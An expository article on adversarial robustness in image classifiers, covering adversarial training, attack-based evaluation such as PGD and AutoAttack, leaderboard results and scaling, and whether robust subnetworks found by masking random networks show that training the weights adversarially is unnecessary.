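# Is adversarial training of the weights necessary for robust deep networks?

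## Adversarial training and the senses in which it could be necessary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. In a common illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly identifies a panda in a photograph but misidentifies it in an altered copy, though a person may see no difference between the two. Christian Szegedy and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that images altered to fool one network often fool others with different layers or training data.

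The usual remedy is adversarial training. The trainer generates adversarial examples during training and uses them to update the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This takes a lot of computation, so it matters whether a network can be robust without it. The answer depends on what "robust" and "necessary" mean.

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. For images, the threat model usually limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm, to at most ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it so that the attacker may use any valid image within distance ε of the original. Under the l∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the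 usual 0–255 scale. The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which leaves room for larger changes to a few pixels.

A network's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a specified attack within the threat model. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, or MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits.

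### Why small changes are enough

A linear classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and answers, say, "cat" if the total is positive. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker's limit is ε = 8/255. To push the score down, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. A single change moves the score by about 0.0003. All of them together move it by

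8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

An image that scored +0.5 now scores −0.46, so the answer flips. Random noise of the same size, with a coin toss deciding the direction of each change, would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, because most of the changes would cancel.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument and claimed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they too behave almost linearly near any given image. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which networks were more nonlinear along the adversarial direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation requires. The example still explains why having thousands of input values helps an attacker so much, but it does not establish why deep networks in particular fail.

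### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a measure of error, small on average over images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

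min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

For the linear classifier the inner maximum has a formula: the worst change costs ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the 0.96 above. A deep network offers no such shortcut, and the trainer has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

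x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, α sets the step size, and the clip brings any value more than ε from its original value back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with seven steps from a random starting point. For example, a pixel value of 120 may move between 112 and 128. If the search starts it at 123 and raising it increases the loss, it moves to 125, 127 and then 128, because 129 is outside the limit. Every value in the image changes in this way at the same time.

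After the seventh step the trainer updates the weights, with learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x′, y)

This is the ordinary update with the adversarial image x′ in place of x. It does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, since the new weights may have a new worst case. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does when the loss function is smooth and x′ is the true worst case. Neither condition holds for deep networks, because they have kinks and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

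Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as an entire step of ordinary training. With seven attack steps and one weight update, each training step takes eight gradient computations instead of one. The trainer cannot make the examples once and reuse them, because each update changes the network they were made to attack.

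Researchers initially hoped that substitutes requiring less computation would work. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on examples made with a single gradient step, the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, this cut a network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or higher. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered during training as well. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step examples at large ε showed no robustness to PGD because they had fitted a narrow family of perturbations.

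### How to measure robustness

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The weaker the attack, the looser the bound. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and any defence around it. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. A transfer attack uses adversarial examples made on a different network. Transfer attacks can be much weaker than white-box attacks, so a defence tested only against them may be much less robust than it appears. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 50.0% under a white-box attack with seven PGD steps. Examples made on an independently trained copy reduced accuracy only to 64.2%, and examples made on an ordinarily trained copy reduced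 it only to 86.0%.

A white-box attack can fail because of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist, so measured robustness exceeds real robustness. This can happen by accident when a network gives its answer a probability of almost 1. The gradient of the usual loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network of this kind, whose accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss but 40.22% under a mixed set of attacks. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, made PGD far more effective.

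Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed signs of masking that anyone can check:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without gradients beats a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not raise the attack's success.
- With no limit at all on the change, the attack still fails on some images.

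They also gave ways around it. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, the attacker runs that step unchanged on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence is random, the gradient from a single draw may point the wrong way. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over many draws, which works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. One defence switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten draws per step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031, roughly 8/255.

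Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. A third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer, and the last, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The variety matters because a network can withstand one attack but not another. One network in their study kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the PGD variants and 0.00% under the other. AutoAttack-rand, the version for randomised models, applies EoT by averaging 20 gradients at each PGD step.

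Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after the defence's designers have fixed every detail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can automate designing such attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all the defences they studied. The public leaderboard RobustBench allows for the difference between AutoAttack and adaptive attacks. It lists each defence's best known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

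### How adversarial training became the default

Much of adversarial training's reputation comes from the failure of other defences. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues held up, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The only other defence that held up was a variant of adversarial training that had made a much weaker claim.

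Adding a second defence to adversarial training could even reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but an attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had trained their network against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so the training included no strong adversarial examples.

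By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen that they chose to study. In the same year Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell by three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The most robust defences in the comparison were variations on adversarial training.

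The failure of about twenty alternatives is a good reason to distrust the next one until somebody has attacked it hard. It does not show that no alternative can work, and Tramèr and colleagues said that the techniques they had defeated might still have some merit.

### Three claims about necessity

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent practically any function, including robust ones, so robust weights exist whether or not adversarial training is used to find them. The difficulty is finding them. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that resistance to adversarial examples "must be encoded in the training procedure somehow", which leaves open at least three claims about whether adversarial training is necessary.

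- Claim A: a network is robust only if someone has fitted its weights to adversarial examples.
- Claim B: a network is robust only if someone has fitted some part of the system to adversarial examples. The part may be the weights, the training data or a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones that says which weights to keep.
- Claim C: the highest robustness measured so far under a given threat model requires adversarial training.

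Claim A is the strongest and implies the other two. A single robust network whose weights were not fitted to adversarial examples would refute it. B could still be true if the network's designers fitted the mask or the data to adversarial examples instead, and C could still be true as long as adversarially trained networks score higher.

A robust network refutes B only if no adversarial example shaped it at any stage. A network whose starting weights were copied from an adversarially trained one would not qualify, even if its later training used no adversarial examples. Any system refutes C if, without adversarial training, it is more robust than the best adversarially trained network on the same data and threat model. Unlike A and B, C can therefore be true for one dataset or date and false for another. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the most robust MNIST network was trained for provable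 guarantees, while variants of adversarial training led on CIFAR-10.

All three claims also need a standard for what counts as "robust". A network that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly stable, but on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is only 10%. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into this behaviour under adversarial training. A serious counterexample needs useful clean accuracy, robust accuracy in the range that adversarial training reaches, and an evaluation that rules out gradient masking.

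In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) claimed to have found such counterexamples to A in subnetworks of untrained random networks that were about as robust as adversarially trained networks of similar size. They used adversarial examples to fit only the mask that selects each subnetwork, and concluded that adversarial training of the weights is "not indispensable".

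## What adversarial training achieves on public benchmarks, and what it costs

On the usual CIFAR-10 test, the best adversarially trained network classifies about 74% of images correctly under attack, compared with none for an ordinarily trained network. These figures come from RobustBench, which ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy. The table below lists the leading networks under l∞ limits on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

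| Dataset and limit | Leading network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training data | Date of standings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | over 316 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 75.22% | 42.66% | 50 million synthetic images | 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | about 200 million | 78.62% | 59.68% | not listed | March 2025 |

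A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the two numbers in its name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic model. Swin-L is a transformer, which combines information from different parts of an image through a mechanism called attention. The synthetic images come from generative models.

The top ten CIFAR-10 entries and the top twelve ImageNet entries all contain an adversarially trained network. The highest-ranked ImageNet entry that may not contain one is a Swin-L from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, in thirteenth place with 53.82% robust accuracy, about six points behind the leader.

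Some entries add a component to a network after adversarial training. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It raised the CIFAR-10 leader's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without the component. The same thing happened with the CIFAR-100 leader and the fourth-ranked CIFAR-10 network. Networks without added components have lost less accuracy to newer attacks. For example, one attack lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's accuracy to only 0.01 points below its AutoAttack result.

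### Where the gains came from

The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 table, so adversarial training has gained about 30 points since 2017. Much of this gain seems to come from data. One architecture, WideResNet-70-16, has 57.14% robust accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, 65.87% with additional data and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10% and then 93.25%. The first two networks come from the same 2020 paper, but the third is from 2023 and its training differed in other ways too.

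Architecture also matters, but how much depends on the starting point. A modified WideResNet improved on that 70.69% by only 0.4 points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a larger effect on ImageNet. Many recent networks begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this first stage with a short stack of convolutions and changed the training scheme. Their version of ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, reached 50.2% robust accuracy, 5.8 points more than an earlier adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T. The changes helped even more against l1 and l2 attacks, which the training had not included.

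*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest comparison of design choices. It covers adversarial training used to adapt a pretrained network to a task with little data. The study tested 1,440 configurations, combining 40 pretrained networks, two losses and three ways of updating the weights on six datasets. Training used l∞ attacks at ε = 4/255. The tests measured accuracy on clean images, on images altered by l∞, l1 and l2 attacks, and on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow.

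One of the two losses was the error on adversarial examples, as in the min-max problem above. The other, called TRADES, adds two terms:

error on the clean image + β × difference between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image

A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy. TRADES did better overall, especially in large networks. Convolutional networks generally did better than attention-based ones. The best results came from networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets, provided the adversarial fine-tuning was long enough and updated all the weights. When fine-tuning was short or updated only the last layer, adversarially pretrained networks were clearly best.

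The preference for convolutions does not fully match the leaderboard, where a transformer ranks first on ImageNet. But the networks in the *Guide* had at most 90 million parameters and were tested on several kinds of perturbation, and the leaderboard's margin is small. One 2023 study entered both a Swin-L and a large ConvNeXt, which scored 59.56% and 58.48%. Every configuration in the *Guide* included some adversarial training, so its results cannot show whether a good architecture could replace that training.

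### Whether more compute would close the gap

The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using the TRADES loss and a ten-step PGD attack. Seven versions of the image generators supplied data of different quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and at 0 the two sets are indistinguishable by this measure.

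They then fitted a formula for the test loss. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, and with the exponents renamed, it is

L = A / Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᶜ / Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵈ

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a minimum that more compute cannot remove. Better synthetic images lower this minimum, but not below E.

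A separate fit showed how best to divide compute between network size and number of training images. With one of the better generators, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 3.6 times larger and trains on about 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, because adding poor images helped less. Earlier record-holders were far from the best division. By following it, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training compute, then beat it by almost three points in a larger run of over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

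The formula, converted from loss to accuracy, predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This is nearly a billion times the compute used for their best network, and it would raise robust accuracy by another 16 percentage points.

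The human figure comes from a small experiment in which people classified images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about one in ten attacked images no longer fits its original label. For example, a picture of a horse may have changed so much that people no longer call it a horse, but a network that gives the same answer as they do is still scored as wrong. The highest score one could reasonably expect is therefore about 90%, not 100%, and the present gap is smaller than it looks.

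I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 10³⁰, because it is extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks trained in one way. The slow growth within the range that Bartoldson and colleagues tested is better supported, and they concluded from it that progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. Two years later, in April 2026, their network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table.

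Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the remaining gap in another way. They took 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70% and looked for images that each network assigned to a class with more than 90% probability. Each search started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. The researchers then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

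(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

Real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. The images that an ordinarily trained network confidently assigned to a class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. A ratio that high means nearly every image is close to one that the network would confidently misclassify, which makes the network easy to attack. For the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250. Adversarial training had reduced it by more than 90%, although that was not its aim, but it was still about 25 times the ratio for real photographs. Most of the images from these networks looked like noise, though a few classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

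This is a correlation across 18 networks, so it does not establish that high dimension makes a network fragile. The 90% threshold is also awkward for robust networks. They typically give only 60–70% probability to real images that they classify correctly, so the images in the comparison may be unusual for them.

### The costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation, and the *Guide* puts the factor at about ten. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, describes this as an obstacle to using adversarial training on very large networks. Some versions need less computation, but they produce less robust networks. The three CIFAR-10 entries that RobustBench labels as fast adversarial training have robust accuracies between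 43% and 45%, close to that of the network of Mądry and colleagues. Other forms of adversarial training have brought a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, to 52.48% without extra data.

Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 34.96% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 12.5 points lower, at 64.02%. The drop can be much smaller with a lot of training data. A WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 million synthetic images has 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% clean accuracy, compared with 94.78% clean accuracy for the ordinarily trained version.

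Combining networks can recover some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust network and a second network. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean accuracy, almost eight points above the most robust single network, and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, but it requires running two networks.

Another risk is that a network fits the particular attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when they trained with one-step attacks. Training with several steps largely prevents it, but testing against a single attack can still overstate the network's robustness. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reported 58% robust accuracy for a network that later scored 53.42% against AutoAttack. Some of that difference may come from a weak test attack rather than from overfitting. For recent networks, accuracy against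 a 40-step PGD attack is usually only about one percentage point higher than against AutoAttack.

Adversarial training has a larger weakness when the change to the image lies outside the threat model. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinarily trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks adversarially trained against l∞ attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the training did not cover it.

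Adversarial training does especially badly on fog. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, it helps on CIFAR-10, according to Croce and colleagues. But on ImageNet, they report 36.09% accuracy on corrupted images for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2, 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 67.55% for the best network in the same table. The architectures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to expect that a network robust to small l∞ changes will accurately classify images taken in bad weather or with a poor camera.

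### What the standings say about necessity

The standings are good evidence for claim C, that the highest measured robustness requires adversarial training, at least on these three datasets under l∞. The ordinarily trained networks score zero, so scale and ordinary training don't produce robustness by default. The standings are much weaker evidence for claims A and B, that no robust network exists without some fitting to adversarial examples.

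One reason is that adversarial training has had years of tuning, hundreds of millions of synthetic images and training runs of over 10²¹ operations, while the alternatives have had nothing comparable. For example, the CIFAR-10 table includes a five-layer network trained for provable guarantees, which has 32.64% robust accuracy. The leading network has 94 layers, so comparing the two scores can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of size and data.

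RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues chose these rules to keep out gradient masking. The rules are sensible for a benchmark with a standard attack, but a randomised defence could be robust and still be ineligible.

The list is incomplete even for adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* claimed new AutoAttack records on ImageNet with very large networks and web-scale data, but its networks are missing from the ImageNet table. The subnetworks of Fu and colleagues are missing from the CIFAR-10 table too. A single fixed subnetwork would satisfy the entry rules, so we can't infer from its absence how robust it is.

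## Search experiments: robust subnetworks inside random networks

The search by Fu and colleagues builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns ordinary accuracy. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks, removed many of the weights, reset the rest to their random starting values and trained them again. The small networks, which they called winning tickets, were about as accurate as the large ones. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis, as *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (2024) defines it, is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that is accurate without training. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues introduced edge-popup, a method for finding such subnetworks. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), they used it to find a subnetwork of a random Wide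 ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. There are also proofs that good subnetworks exist, but they don't guarantee that a search will find them.

Early work on lottery tickets and robustness still trained the weights, and its findings conflicted. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes one study in which researchers could not make subnetworks both accurate and robust by training them from their original starting weights, and another that reported good robustness in a lottery ticket setting. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, removed 90% of the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet18 and adversarially trained the rest again. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network had 47.09% robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 49.40% for the full one. Results like this don't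 test claim A, that robustness requires weights fitted to adversarial examples, because the weights were fitted that way. Fu and colleagues asked whether choosing which random weights to keep could be enough.

### How the search works

Nobody can try every subnetwork. A single layer of 1,000 weights has more than 10¹³⁹ different subsets of 100. Edge-popup uses gradients instead, and Fu and colleagues added adversarial examples to it:

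1. Draw all the weights at random and never change them. Give each weight a score, which the search can change.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero. The result is the mask, and the share of weights kept is the remaining ratio.
3. Attack the masked network with seven steps of PGD (PGD-7) on a batch of training images.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and change the scores so as to lower it.
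5. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

The search made 160 passes through the training images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it made 100 passes and used a one-step attack from a random starting point, which takes much less computation. The final mask defines a subnetwork that Fu and colleagues call a robust scratch ticket.

In the notation of the min-max problem for adversarial training, the objective is

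min over s of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(m(s) ⊙ θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here s is the list of scores, m(s) is the mask that keeps the weights with the k highest scores, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The inner maximum is the same attack as in adversarial training, but the outer minimum is over s instead of θ.

Step 4 has a technical obstacle. A small change to a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient of the loss with respect to the score is zero. Occasionally a small change moves a weight into or out of the top k, and the loss jumps. Neither case gives a useful direction. Straight-through estimation gets around this by using the real mask to compute the loss but treating the mask as equal to the scores when computing the gradient. The update, with learning rate η, is then

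sᵢ ← sᵢ − η · ∂L/∂mᵢ

where ∂L/∂mᵢ measures how the loss would change if a little more of weight i were switched on. This quantity exists for removed weights too, so a removed weight can return.

This example works through one full update of a classifier with four weights, two of which the mask keeps. The classifier multiplies each kept weight by its input value, adds the products to get z, and outputs "cat" if z is positive. The input is an image of a cat, with values 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. The attacker's limit is 0.1, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is small when z is large.

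| Weight | Value | Old score | Kept before | Attacked input | ∂L/∂mᵢ | New score | Kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.50 | yes | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.525 | yes |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | yes | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.375 | no |
| 3 | +1 | 0.38 | no | 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.420 | yes |
| 4 | −1 | 0.10 | no | 0.2 | +0.10 | 0.090 | no |

Before the attack, z is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer is correct. The attacker lowers the first input and raises the second, which brings z down to 0. The other two inputs don't affect the masked network, so the attacker doesn't change them. At z = 0, the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit that z rises, so ∂L/∂mᵢ is −0.5 times the weight times the attacked input. With a learning rate of 0.1, m₃ overtakes m₂, and the third weight replaces the second in the mask. The new subnetwork gives z = 1.4 on the original image, and the worst attack within the limit lowers z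 only to 1.2. All four weights still have their original values.

The search takes at least as much computation as adversarial training, because it runs the same attack on every batch and computes a gradient for every score in the full network, no matter how few weights the mask keeps.

### How robust the subnetworks are

Fu and colleagues mostly tested their subnetworks with PGD-20, the 20-step attack, at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained ResNet18 had 81.73% clean accuracy and 50.19% robust accuracy. A subnetwork with 20% of the weights of a random ResNet18 was only 2.43 points lower in clean accuracy and 2.08 points lower in robust accuracy. Keeping between 5% and 40% of the weights gave comparable results. Subnetworks with fewer weights had too little capacity, and those with many more were too similar to the original random network.

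A larger random network gave better subnetworks. A subnetwork with 10% of the weights of a random WideResNet32 had 60% fewer parameters than the adversarially trained ResNet18, and its robust accuracy was 1.14 points higher. Its robust accuracy of 51.39% was also slightly higher than the 50.48% of an earlier WideResNet32 subnetwork that kept 20% of the weights and that Bai Li and colleagues had adversarially trained.

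Fu, Yu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials of Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, also give results under AutoAttack, a stricter test:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Dense, adversarially trained | 5% kept | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 46.39% | 45.75% | 45.30% | 42.55% | 45.14% | 42.19% | 42.18% |
| WideResNet32 | 49.66% | 48.90% | 43.91% | 46.80% | 48.91% | 48.28% | 44.46% |

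The gap for the ResNet18 subnetwork with 20% of the weights grows from 2.08 to 3.84 points, but the subnetwork with 5% is within a point of the dense network. The results fluctuate as the remaining ratio changes, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring subnetworks may be chance. The WideResNet32 subnetwork with 10% of the weights has 43.91% robust accuracy at 8/255, which may be a misprint. Its robust accuracy at 12/255 is almost the same, 43.67%, and its accuracy under a different attack is in line with its neighbours.

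Gradient masking is unlikely to explain results this close to those of adversarial training. The 5% ResNet18 subnetwork also kept 61.18% accuracy under the gradient-free Bandits attack, far more than under AutoAttack, and masking does not produce that pattern.

These results are strong evidence against claim A, at least if setting a weight to zero doesn't count as fitting it. They are weaker evidence about claim C, that the highest measured robustness requires adversarial training, because the dense networks used for comparison were not the most robust available. Fu and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 is six percentage points below the 52.48% that better forms of adversarial training have reached with the same architecture.

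Fu and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on l2 attacks, which neither the search nor the training had included. At a small limit of 0.5, the dense WideResNet32 had 63.94% robust accuracy and the subnetwork with 20% of the weights had 67.54%. At a limit of 2.0, the gap was wider, with 34.66% for the dense network and 43.51% for the subnetwork. They concluded that their subnetworks overfit less to one kind of attack. That would be an advantage over adversarial training, but they tested only with PGD, and a stronger l2 attack might narrow the gap.

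### ImageNet and what the comparison matches

On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared subnetworks of larger random networks with an adversarially trained ResNet18 that had about as many parameters.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet18, adversarially trained | 11.17 | 56.25% | 37.09% | 50.41% | 25.46% |
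| 40% of a random ResNet50 | 9.41 | 53.84% | 35.24% | 46.36% | 21.99% |
| 25% of a random ResNet101 | 10.62 | 60.56% | 40.65% | 54.84% | 26.68% |

The ResNet101 subnetwork scores higher at both limits, by 3.56 and 1.22 points. But the two networks are matched only in number of parameters. The subnetwork has 101 layers, while the other has 18, and it takes much more computation to run on ordinary hardware, which gains little speed from scattered zeros. A fairer test of what adversarial training adds would include an adversarially trained ResNet101, either dense or with the same number of weights as the subnetwork. The ImageNet comparison includes neither. On CIFAR-10, where Fu and colleagues compared each subnetwork with its own dense network, the dense network usually scored higher.

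The ResNet50 subnetwork is less robust than the ResNet18 subnetwork, so extra depth doesn't guarantee more robustness. The random network has to be large enough to contain a robust subnetwork.

### Which random networks and masks work

The search can only choose among the weights it is given, so how they are drawn ought to matter. Fu and colleagues compared four initialisations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: Kaiming normal, Kaiming uniform, Xavier normal and signed Kaiming constant. The first three draw weights of many sizes from a bell-shaped or flat distribution. Signed Kaiming constant gives all the weights in a layer the same size and picks only their signs at random. The search found robust subnetworks with all four, but signed Kaiming constant gave the best robust and clean accuracy at every remaining ratio, and they used it for the other experiments.

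Each layer of their main subnetworks therefore contains only three values: a positive constant, its negative and zero. The information is in which connections exist and whether they are positive or negative, so the exact sizes of the weights, which adversarial training uses so much computation to adjust, can't be what makes these networks robust.

The search also works best when the mask can pick individual weights. Fu and colleagues tried masks that remove whole rows of a convolutional filter, whole kernels or whole channels. Rows and kernels worked, but with a larger loss of robustness. With whole channels, the search found no subnetwork with decent robustness. They explain that a large block of random weights is unlikely to be useful without training. Masking whole channels also leaves far fewer options, since a layer that connects 256 input channels to 256 output channels with 3 × 3 kernels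 has 589,824 weights but only 256 output channels to choose from.

Using a weaker attack during the search was less of a problem. Searches with one-step attacks also found robust subnetworks, though PGD-7 found better ones when the same fraction of weights was kept. Fu and colleagues therefore expected attacks stronger than PGD-7 to find even better subnetworks.

### Training the weights as well

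If adversarial training of the weights did something that selection cannot, adding it to a finished subnetwork should help a lot. Fu and colleagues tried this, adversarially training some subnetworks from their existing random weights and others from new random weights.

When 1% to 20% of the weights remained, training the subnetwork from its existing weights mostly gave the best results, but the gain over leaving it untrained was small, ranging from -0.22 to 3.52 points. When 5% to 20% remained, training from new random weights was no better than leaving the subnetwork untrained, and sometimes worse, so the mask suits the particular weights it was chosen for. When only 1% remained, training from new weights did beat the untrained subnetwork in the large WideResNet32.

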